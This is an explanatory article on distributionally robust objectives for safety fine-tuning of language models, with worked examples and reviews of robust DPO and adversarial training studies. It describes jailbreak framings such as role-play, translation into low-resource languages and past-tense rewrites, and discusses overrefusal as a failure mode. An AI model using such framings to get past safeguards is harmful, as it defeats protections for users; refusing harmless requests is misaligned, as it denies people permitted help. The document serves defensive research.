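# Distributionally robust objectives for safety fine-tuning over worst-case prompt distributions

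## What does it mean to train a model for its worst-case prompts?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a statistical model to keep its error low even under the worst distribution of inputs within a chosen set. Ordinary training minimises the average error over one fixed collection of examples. Researchers have begun to apply DRO to safety fine-tuning, which further trains a large language model to decline harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. The inputs here are prompts, so the worst distribution is the mix on which the model performs most poorly. Few experiments have tested the idea directly on refusals, and they used small open models. Much of the theory and most of the older evidence come from classification tasks and from training on human preferences.

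### Safety fine-tuning and its two kinds of error

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines fine-tuning in its glossary as adapting the model with additional data, either for one task or to make it more useful generally. In safety fine-tuning, the additional data pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with useful answers.

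Harmful and harmless prompts can share most of their words. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write pairs of questions that share a verb, such as one about constructing a false narrative and one about constructing a sturdy bridge. The two differ in the user's purpose, which a prompt may leave unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework, which could be for a July display or a bomb. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional aim of safety training as a refusal boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the user's intent. The paper regards this as strong protection against openly malicious prompts but brittle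 when the prompt obscures the user's intent. OpenAI has since switched to training models to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, but research on worst-case safety training still mostly treats the choice as refusing or answering.

A jailbreak exploits that brittleness by changing how a harmful request is presented without changing the request itself. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a harmful request inside a framing, such as role-play or a hypothetical scenario, meant to get past the model's refusal training. Translating the request into a language that is rare in the training data can have a similar effect.

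Researchers measure two kinds of error. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer. Methods for judging which answers are harmful vary. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) uses the majority vote of three classifier models, while Han and colleagues have a single language model score each answer against a published template. ASRs from different papers therefore may not measure quite the same thing. Overrefusal, the opposite error, is refusing a harmless request. Two common tests for it are XSTest and OR-Bench, both collections of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. Gupta and colleagues add lookalike prompts, which are harmless requests in a form typical of jailbreaks, such as a long role-play preamble.

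Attack success rate (ASR) and overrefusal rate are only informative together, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Current models also already have low overrefusal rates, which further training could raise. Anthropic reported very low rates for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

Three fine-tuning methods recur in this literature. One is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the model gives a target answer to a prompt. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target. Han and colleagues found that models trained on a fixed set of such answers tend to memorise surface forms and perform poorly on unfamiliar ones.

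In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward can be rewritten in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Training can then directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. In a safety dataset, the preferred answer to a harmful prompt would usually be a refusal.

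### The average-loss objective and the DRO objective

All three methods produce a loss or a reward for each example, and all three normally average it. DRO alters the averaging. Write θ for the model's parameters, (x, y) for a prompt with its target answer, and ℓ for the loss. The nominal distribution P̂ is the distribution of prompts in the training data. The uncertainty set 𝒬 is the set of distributions among which training looks for the worst case. In the notation of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the two objectives are:

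$$
\underbrace{\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]}_{\text{average-loss training}}
\qquad\qquad
\underbrace{\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]}_{\text{DRO}}
$$

On the left-hand side, we choose the model with the smallest mean loss over the training data. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). On the right-hand side, we first find, for each candidate model, the distribution Q in the set that makes its expected loss largest ("sup" is, for practical purposes, a maximum). We then choose the model for which this largest loss is smallest. Ramesh and colleagues describe their version as a zero-sum game in which one player sets the weights on the data and the other sets the model.

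The effect of the robust objective depends mostly on the choice of 𝒬. If 𝒬 contains only P̂, the two objectives coincide. If it contains every possible weighting of the training prompts, the right-hand side becomes the loss on the single worst prompt, which might be a typing error or a mislabelled example. Practical sets lie between these extremes, often with a radius that limits how far Q may move from P̂. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very general set can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to implausible distributions.

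The procedure differs only slightly from ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) gives DRO versions of DPO and of both stages of RLHF. To train the reward model, each step draws a small batch of examples, computes the loss on each, and finds the permitted weights that maximise the weighted loss. The update then uses those weights instead of the equal weights used in ordinary training. When the language model trains on rewards, it maximises the smallest expected reward over the permitted distributions.

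A small invented example shows what changes. Suppose that the harmful prompts in a training set are of three kinds.

| Kind of harmful prompt | Share of the data | Mean loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain requests | 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 15% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Requests in a low-resource language | 5% | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| All prompts | 100% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

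If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of refusing, these values correspond to typical refusal probabilities of about 95%, 67% and 30%. The average of 0.16 corresponds to about 85%, which doesn't describe any of the three kinds well. Now let 𝒬 contain every mixture of the three kinds. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the low-resource language, and the DRO objective equals 1.20.

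The two objectives rank improvements differently. Lowering the loss on plain requests from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the average by 0.032, the same reduction as lowering the loss on the low-resource language from 1.20 to 0.56. These changes are equally good under average-loss training, even though the first improves refusals that were already reliable and the second fixes a serious weakness. An update that halves the low-resource loss to 0.60 but doubles the loss on plain requests to 0.10 raises the average from 0.16 to 0.17, so it is worse under average-loss training. It is better under DRO because it halves the worst loss.

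### Why want the worst case, and what might it cost?

The argument for DRO in safety is that attackers choose their prompts. The shares in the table reflect what the developer collected, and an attacker who notices that role-play fails will switch to translation. If the harmful prompts in deployment were 10% plain, 30% role-play and 60% low-resource, the same model's average loss would be 0.845, more than five times its average in training. Han and colleagues tested each defended model against this kind of attacker by training a separate language model with reinforcement learning to find prompts that worked on it. The prompts a model faces then depend on its own weaknesses, which is roughly what the inner maximisation in DRO represents.

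Real attackers can also try repeatedly. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), success rates for one class of attack had declined over time, but sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers patch known weaknesses while attackers look for others. It also cites findings that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages with little training data, which makes the third row of the table plausible.

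This argument is limited because most users are not attackers, and performance closer to the average matters more for them. Even among attackers, few will find the worst mix of prompts. Ramesh and colleagues concede that a worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. Safety fine-tuning raises two more specific worries.

One problem is overrefusal. A model that refuses everything attains the lowest possible loss on harmful prompts under either objective, so training must also reward it for answering harmless ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, apply DRO to the loss on harmful prompts and, where the underlying method calls for it, add an ordinary average loss on harmless ones. Extra weight on the hardest attacks can upset the balance between these two terms. The hardest attacks may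 also share a form. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, point out that when role-play or translation appears only with harmful requests in training, the model can learn to treat the form itself as a cue for refusal. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues saw refusals of lookalike prompts rise sharply after training on jailbreaks alone.

Training on the worst mixture can also be unstable. In the table, that mixture puts all its weight on low-resource requests, which make up 5% of the data. A batch of 32 prompts drawn at random contains fewer than two of them on average, and about one batch in five contains none, so the updates depend on very few examples and vary a good deal from step to step. Once the low-resource loss drops below the role-play loss, all the weight jumps to role-play, and it may jump back. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the reweighting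 for numerical stability.

### Reweighting prompts and generating new ones

Papers on robust safety training often conflate two ideas when they refer to the worst case. One is reweighting, which changes how much each existing prompt counts in training, and the other is generating harder prompts that were not in the data.

WARDEN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is a fairly pure example of reweighting. It builds on continuous adversarial training, which makes small worst-case changes to a prompt's embedding (the vectors that represent its words) and trains the model to resist them. WARDEN keeps the same attack search, optimiser and training budget, and changes only how the resulting losses are weighted, where the original method averages them uniformly. Gupta and colleagues use a blunter version that in effect gives each prompt a weight of one or zero. They sampled 64 answers to each of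 5,000 candidate prompts, kept the prompts that sometimes but not always drew a harmful answer, and trained on the half of these that failed most often.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) presents Distributional Adversarial Training, one of the methods that generate prompts. The paper starts from the observation that models trained against elaborate attacks still fail when someone rewrites a request in the past tense or translates it, because the fixed training set never covered such prompts. Given a harmful answer, a diffusion language model, which represents prompts and answers jointly, fills in prompts that would plausibly lead to it. For each harmful behaviour, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts, tested them on the model under training, and kept the 16 most effective, for a total of 1,600. They then ran continuous adversarial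 training on these prompts. Despite its name, the method averages over the generated prompts and does not search an uncertainty set for the worst distribution of them.

The difference matters because reweighting can only change the weight of prompts already in the data. In the three-way example, DRO can raise the low-resource language from 5% of the weight to 100%, but if the data contain no past-tense requests, their weight stays at zero whatever the radius. (Some uncertainty sets also let prompts move a short distance, so the distinction is not strict.) Generating prompts has the opposite weakness, because new prompts that turn out to be easy dilute the hard ones in the average. The two approaches are easy to combine, as WARDEN does when it reweights freshly perturbed embeddings, but a result for the combination cannot show which part produced the gain. Comparisons that isolate one part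 are more informative. Zhang and colleagues keep the generation of attacks fixed and vary the weighting. Hu and colleagues compare their method with continuous adversarial training on the original data, using the same number of updates.

### Two shared abbreviations

GRPO usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those with above-average reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves memory by removing the need for a separate network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. The "group" is a set of answers to one prompt, and the method does not optimise for the worst case. Ramesh and colleagues used the same acronym for Group Robust Preference Optimization, where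 a group is a population of users or a category of prompts and training minimises the loss of the worst-off group. They call the version with the DPO loss GR-DPO, but "group-robust DPO" is less easily confused with the other method.

DRO also stands for Directed Representation Optimization, a 2024 method from Zheng and colleagues that is easy to confuse with distributionally robust optimization because it also concerns safety. It leaves the model's weights frozen and optimises a safety prompt, the instructions placed before a user's message. The method treats the prompt as a sequence of adjustable vectors and tunes them to move the model's internal representations of harmful queries towards refusal and those of harmless queries away from it. Optimising one widely used safety prompt reduced the share of harmful test queries that models complied with from 10.3% to 1.4%. The method uses no uncertainty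 set or worst-case distribution, so this result is not evidence about distributionally robust optimization.

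## Which shifts in the prompt distribution can the objective cover?

DRO prepares a model only for the distributions in its uncertainty set, so the set determines which changes in users' and attackers' prompts the objective covers. Most sets in use either reweight the training prompts or alter them.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea of optimizing for a worst-case distribution to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance includes many implausible ones, because very different distributions can share both. Later work often uses the set of distributions within some distance of the observed data.

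Each training prompt i, from 1 to n, has a nominal weight pᵢ (usually 1/n), a loss ℓᵢ and a weight qᵢ in a candidate distribution. For a set that only reweights the training prompts, the worst-case loss is the largest value of Σ qᵢℓᵢ that the set permits. This section reuses the invented example from the previous one, which has three kinds of harmful prompts: plain requests (80% of the harmful prompts, loss 0.05), role-play jailbreaks (15%, 0.40) and requests in a low-resource language (5%, 1.20). For simplicity, every prompt has the mean loss of its kind.

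### Group weights and CVaR

In group DRO, the developer sorts prompts into groups and lets only the groups' shares change. If P_g is the distribution of prompts within group g, the set and its worst-case loss are:

$$
\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_g q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\},
\qquad
\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell].
$$

In group DRO, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the hardest group, but the mix of prompts inside each group stays fixed. If a handful of role-play prompts are much harder than the rest, group DRO can't shift weight towards them unless they form their own group.

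This basic version has no radius. A developer could add one by capping each group's share of the mixture at, say, twice its share of the data. The worst mixture would then be 60% plain requests, 30% role-play and 10% low-resource language, with a loss of 0.27.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) applies the same kind of cap to each prompt separately, so it needs no groups. For a fraction α, the set contains every weighting with qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α. The worst weighting gives the highest-loss prompts the maximum weight until the weights add up to one, and gives all other prompts zero. CVaR is thus the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the data. With α = 10%, the worst tenth consists of all the low-resource requests and a third of the role-play jailbreaks, so CVaR is (0.05 × 1.20 + 0.05 × 0.40) / 0.10 = 0.80.

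There is an equivalent formula that avoids sorting the prompts by loss. Take any threshold η, and write (a)₊ for a when a is positive and for zero otherwise. Since the weights sum to one and none exceeds pᵢ/α,

$$
\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+ .
$$

The two sides are equal when the hardest prompts carry the maximum weight and η is the loss that separates the worst α from the rest. CVaR is therefore the smallest value of the right-hand side over all η. In the example η = 0.40, and the formula gives 0.40 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.80 again. Minimising over η and the model's parameters together turns the min–max problem into an ordinary minimisation.

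Lowering the fraction α acts like increasing the radius. CVaR equals the average loss of 0.16 at α = 100%, rises to 0.27 at 50%, and reaches 1.20 at 5% or below.

### The KL ball and its exponential weights

CVaR gives no weight to a prompt whose loss is just below the threshold. Sets built from an f-divergence can make the weights change more gradually. Kuhn and colleagues, who write φ for f, define such a divergence using a convex function with φ(1) = 0. On a finite dataset, the set contains every weighting q whose divergence from the original weighting p, Σ pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ), is at most the radius ρ. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, and the sum then simplifies to Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

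To find the worst distribution in a KL ball, we maximise Σ qᵢℓᵢ subject to the limit on the divergence and to the weights summing to one. Attach a multiplier τ to the first constraint and μ to the second:

$$
L(q,\tau,\mu)=\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\Big(\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}-\rho\Big)-\mu\Big(\sum_i q_i-1\Big).
$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each qᵢ is zero:

$$
\ell_i-\tau\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+1\Big)-\mu=0
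\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
q_i=p_i\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\mu-\tau}{\tau}\Big).
$$

The part of the exponent that contains μ is the same for every prompt. It only scales the weights so that they sum to one, which leaves:

$$
q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j p_j\,e^{\ell_j/\tau}.
$$

Each prompt's weight is thus its nominal weight times the exponential of its loss divided by τ, and τ is the temperature. To obtain the worst-case loss itself, note that log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = ℓᵢ/τ − log Z. Multiplying by qᵢ and summing shows that the divergence equals (1/τ) Σ qᵢℓᵢ − log Z. When we substitute this into L, the expected losses cancel and τρ + τ log Z remains. The worst-case loss is the smallest value of this expression over all temperatures:

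$$
\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big\}.
$$

The last term is a log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation to the maximum. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is the weighted average Σ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ, so a training step can compute the weights, hold them fixed and take the gradient of the weighted loss.

In the example, lowering the temperature moves weight from plain requests to the low-resource language:

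| Temperature | Plain | Role-play | Low-resource | Expected loss | KL divergence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1.86 |
| Near zero | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 3.00 |

For a radius of 0.38, the formula gives a temperature of 0.5. Once the radius reaches log 20 (about 3.00), the ball contains the distribution that puts all its weight on the low-resource language, so a larger radius changes nothing.

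Many implementations instead fix the temperature to avoid the search over τ. The radius then varies during training. Suppose the temperature stays at 0.5 and the loss on low-resource requests falls from 1.20 to 0.40. The weights become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, and the divergence falls from 0.38 to 0.05. The objective moves closer to the average loss as the losses become more equal, whereas with a fixed radius it would keep searching equally far from the data.

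### Chi-square and total variation balls

The chi-square divergence uses φ(s) = (s − 1)², so it measures the mean squared change in relative weight. The CVaR argument works here too, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in place of the cap. Because the mean of (qᵢ/pᵢ)² is one plus the divergence,

$$
\sup_{\chi^2(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}\Big\}.
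$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to pᵢ(ℓᵢ − η)₊, so they grow linearly with the loss, whereas KL weights grow exponentially. If the radius is small enough that every prompt has positive weight, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.27, so a radius of 1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.43.

Total variation (TV) distance uses φ(s) = ½|s − 1| and measures how much probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Among prompts in the data, the worst case within radius ρ moves a total probability of ρ from the easiest prompts to the hardest. With ρ = 0.2, the share of plain requests falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the share of prompts in the low-resource language rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

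| Set | Plain | Role-play | Low-resource | Worst-case loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average-loss training | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| TV, radius 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Chi-square, radius 1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| KL, temperature 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Group DRO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The radii in the table are not comparable, and other settings would change the ranking of the worst-case losses. The balls differ more fundamentally in how they distribute the extra weight. The chi-square ball gives more of it to role-play jailbreaks, which are of middling difficulty, than the KL ball does, and the TV ball gives them none of it. The TV ball also behaves differently when it weights individual prompts instead of kinds of prompts. In a batch of 32 with a radius of 0.2, it raises the hardest prompt's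 weight from 3% to about 23%, so one mislabelled example can dominate an update.

### Why reweighting cannot reach a new kind of attack

The KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to a prompt with pᵢ = 0. Kuhn and colleagues show that the same holds for the chi-square divergence above. CVaR caps the weight of such a prompt at 0/α = 0, and group DRO only mixes existing groups. This is why no radius could include the past-tense requests from the previous section.

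Taken literally, the restriction excludes almost every realistic distribution of prompts, since few users will type a training prompt word for word. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) argues that, for the same reason, a KL ball around the observed data typically fails as a confidence set, meaning a set that contains the true distribution with a stated probability. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that such balls leave out too many relevant distributions.

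The restriction is less severe in practice because a model generalises between similar prompts. For example, putting extra weight on one role-play jailbreak also changes how the model responds to others. A reweighting set can therefore cover changes in the proportions of known kinds of prompts, provided that the model handles unseen prompts of each kind much as it handles the training prompts. The set does not include new kinds of attack. Reweighting may still help against them if what the model learns from hard jailbreaks transfers, but only experiments on held-out attacks can establish that.

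Some divergences, such as KL with its arguments reversed and unrestricted total variation, do permit weight outside the data. Kuhn and colleagues relate unrestricted total variation to a model from robust statistics in which an arbitrary distribution supplies a fixed fraction of the samples. This resembles a chatbot that gets up to a fraction ρ of its traffic from attackers, who may send anything. But the worst case then includes the worst prompt that anyone could write. Total variation treats every new prompt as equally far from the data, so it can't limit the search to plausible ones.

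### Wasserstein balls and adversarial training

The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart two prompts are. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand, where the distance reflects the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Let c(x, x′) be the work of moving one unit of probability from prompt x′ to prompt x, for instance the squared distance between their embeddings. The uncertainty set contains every distribution that can be produced from the training data with total work of at most B. These distributions may put weight on prompts that are not in the data, provided they are close enough.

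The derivation of the dual starts from a transport plan. For each training prompt xᵢ, the plan specifies a distribution γᵢ of destinations. Assume that a prompt keeps its target answer yᵢ when it moves, so a prompt paired with a refusal stays paired with a refusal. We maximise the expected loss at the destinations, subject to the budget:

$$
\max_{\gamma}\ \sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\gamma_i}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y_i))\big]
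\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\gamma_i}\big[c(x,x_i)\big]\le B .
$$

Now replace the budget with a price λ per unit of cost. For a fixed price, the quantity to maximise is

$$
\lambda B+\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\gamma_i}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y_i))-\lambda\,c(x,x_i)\big].
$$

The budget was the only thing that linked the prompts, so each one can now go to its own most damaging destination, where the loss minus the travel cost is largest. For every price this gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the best bound comes from minimising over λ:

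$$
\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda B+\sum_i p_i\,\sup_x\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y_i))-\lambda\,c(x,x_i)\big]\Big\}.
$$

Kuhn and colleagues cite several proofs that the bound is exact under general conditions. When B is zero, the penalty can rise until no move is worthwhile, and the formula returns the average loss. A larger budget lowers the penalty and allows longer moves.

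The maximisation over x is a search for a jailbreak near each training prompt. This search is difficult because words are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow from one to the next. A common workaround is to search over embeddings instead. If eᵢ is the embedding of prompt i, the inner problem is to find a small vector δ that makes ℓ(eᵢ + δ) large.

This is very close to continuous adversarial training, and one version of the Wasserstein distance makes the match exact. Rahimian and Mehrotra's review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives the definition of the order-infinity distance, which depends on the longest move in the plan instead of the average cost. With a radius of ρ, every embedding may then travel up to ρ, and the worst-case loss is

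$$
\sum_i p_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho}\ell(\theta;(e_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)).
$$

Continuous adversarial training changes each prompt's position but keeps its nominal weight, so it is already a form of DRO even though it averages over prompts. WARDEN, the method from the previous section, adds reweighting to it.

With an average budget, some prompts can move much further than others. Suppose the cost is the squared distance, the budget is B = ρ², and the moves are small enough that the loss changes linearly. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of prompt i. The inner maximum of gᵢ·δ − λ‖δ‖² lies at δ = gᵢ/(2λ) and equals ‖gᵢ‖²/(4λ). Minimising over the price then gives

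$$
\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\approx\;\sum_i p_i\ell_i+\rho\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i\|g_i\|^2}.
$$

For small radii, Wasserstein DRO thus amounts to average-loss training with a penalty on steep gradients. Suppose the gradients in the example have length 0.5 for plain requests, 1 for role-play jailbreaks and 2 for low-resource requests. At a radius of 0.1, these prompts move by about 0.07, 0.13 and 0.27 respectively, and the loss rises from 0.16 to 0.23. The distances depend on how steep the loss is, so a prompt that the model refuses reliably can still move a long way if a small change to its embedding would undo the refusal. KL-DRO would give the same prompt very little weight.

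### Do nearby embeddings mean the same thing?

The usefulness of a Wasserstein ball is limited by its distance measure. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* reports a numerical test in which a Wasserstein set produced a more realistic worst case than a divergence-based set. The test compared histograms, where the distance between two values has an obvious meaning, unlike the distance between two prompts.

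Most points in embedding space correspond to no text, so some of the protection covers inputs that an attacker who can only type words cannot produce. Training on these points may still help if it makes the model less sensitive to small changes in each prompt's embedding, which is the hope behind continuous adversarial training.

Harmfulness poses a harder problem because it doesn't track the distance between prompts. A translated request may share no words with the original and have quite different embeddings, yet it has the same meaning. The questions from Zheng and colleagues about constructing a false narrative and a sturdy bridge share most of their wording but need different answers. A ball wide enough to include the translation may also include harmless neighbours. The derivation above attaches a refusal to every destination of a harmful prompt, so the model would learn to refuse those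 neighbours too. A narrower ball makes this less likely but excludes the translation.

A similar trade-off appears in more general work on DRO. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) warns that a Wasserstein ball can contain unrealistic distributions and that protecting against them makes decisions needlessly conservative. The usual remedy is to add constraints that exclude such distributions. For prompts, a suitable constraint would have to keep the request's purpose fixed while letting its wording change. Mandal and colleagues leave open how to design a distance specifically for text.

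### KL and Wasserstein sets in preference training

The most developed applications of these sets to language models come from training on human preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of DPO. The uncertainty set covers the prompt, the two answers and the preference label together, so the worst case may involve different preferences as well as different prompts.

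The KL version, KLDPO, computes the DPO loss on each pair, gives each pair an exponential weight as above, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Its formula subtracts the mean loss inside the exponential, but the mean cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds the gradient penalty from the small-radius approximation, which requires a gradient with respect to the input as well as the parameters. Because of this extra computation, the researchers tested only KLDPO on their largest model.

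They tested the methods under three kinds of shift. In the smallest experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture changed, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. Next they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 criteria. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five evaluation criteria, including three not used in training.

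For the third test, the researchers sampled ten answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and evaluated the trained models on general benchmarks. On the three-billion-parameter Llama model, the instruction-following score was 0.55 with DPO, 0.62 with WDPO and 0.74 with KLDPO. On the eight-billion-parameter model, KLDPO at a temperature of 0.01 scored higher than DPO on instruction following (0.75 against 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). The larger DPO model scored below the smaller one in mathematics (0.03 against 0.08), so a weak baseline may account for part of KLDPO's gain there.

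The temperatures in these runs were low. At 0.005, the setting for the three-billion-parameter model, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's receives about 22,000 times the weight. Unless the losses are almost identical, a temperature this low puts nearly all the weight on the hardest few pairs. The theory also suggests that low temperatures may increase estimation error, since the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for KLDPO contains a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted temperature falls.

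None of the three experiments measured refusals or attack success. The first two changed what the reward favours but did not deliberately change the kinds of prompt. They support the claim that robust weights can reduce overfitting to one set of preferences, but they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

### Total variation and the choice of radius

Mandal and colleagues address shifts in prompts more explicitly. Their batch-by-batch procedure, described in the previous section, uses a TV ball. They prove that, for a linear reward model, the error from using a batch instead of the full data shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the batch size.

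They trained two-billion-parameter Gemma and seven-billion-parameter Mistral models on Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data, and evaluated them partly on other datasets. RewardBench, one of these, tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Its safety category comes closest to the subject of refusals. For reward models built on Gemma and trained on 400,000 comparisons, the accuracies in per cent, with standard errors over five runs, were:

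| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Average of all categories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| Radius 0.1 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| Radius 0.2 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| Radius 0.4 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| Radius 1.0 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best average gain, 0.6 points at a radius of 0.2, is within the margin of error. Reasoning improved more clearly, but safety did not improve at any radius. Mandal and colleagues attribute the collapse at larger radii to the very wide class of shifts that the model must withstand. The weighting may also contribute, because at a radius of 1.0 the hardest comparison in each batch receives all the weight. Training then ignores most of the data and may follow errors in the labels.

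DPO tolerated much larger radii than the reward model did. On HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the score rose from 69.2 with standard DPO to 70.6 at a radius of 0.8, then fell to 64.5 at 1.0. On MT Bench, which covers general conversation, the score rose from 61.1 to 64.4 at 0.4. A radius that ruins the reward model can therefore be harmless or even useful in DPO, so developers can't reuse one method's setting for the other.

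For reinforcement learning, the researchers used 5,000 training items and scaled the rewards by the worst-case weights. They then measured how often the trained model assigned a higher probability to the better answer in RewardBench. In the safety category, the standard model did so 40.0% of the time and the robust models between 38.5% and 41.2%. These figures come from a single run and show no clear effect. Like the reward-model results, they measure how models rank existing answers, and a model can rank a refusal correctly without generating one in response to a user's prompt.

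### Robust regression to relative rewards

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) applies KL, chi-square and Wasserstein sets to REBEL, a method that replaces DPO's classification of preferences with regression. For each prompt, the current model writes two answers and a reward model scores both. REBEL then trains the language model to make the change in the answers' relative log-probability match the difference in their rewards, using squared error as the loss. With KL and chi-square sets, DRO gives more weight to the answer pairs with the largest errors. With Wasserstein sets, it adds a gradient penalty to the loss.

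The model writes new answers in every round, so the nominal distribution changes during training, but the prompts still come from a fixed distribution. Generating new answers therefore doesn't overcome the limit on new kinds of attack.

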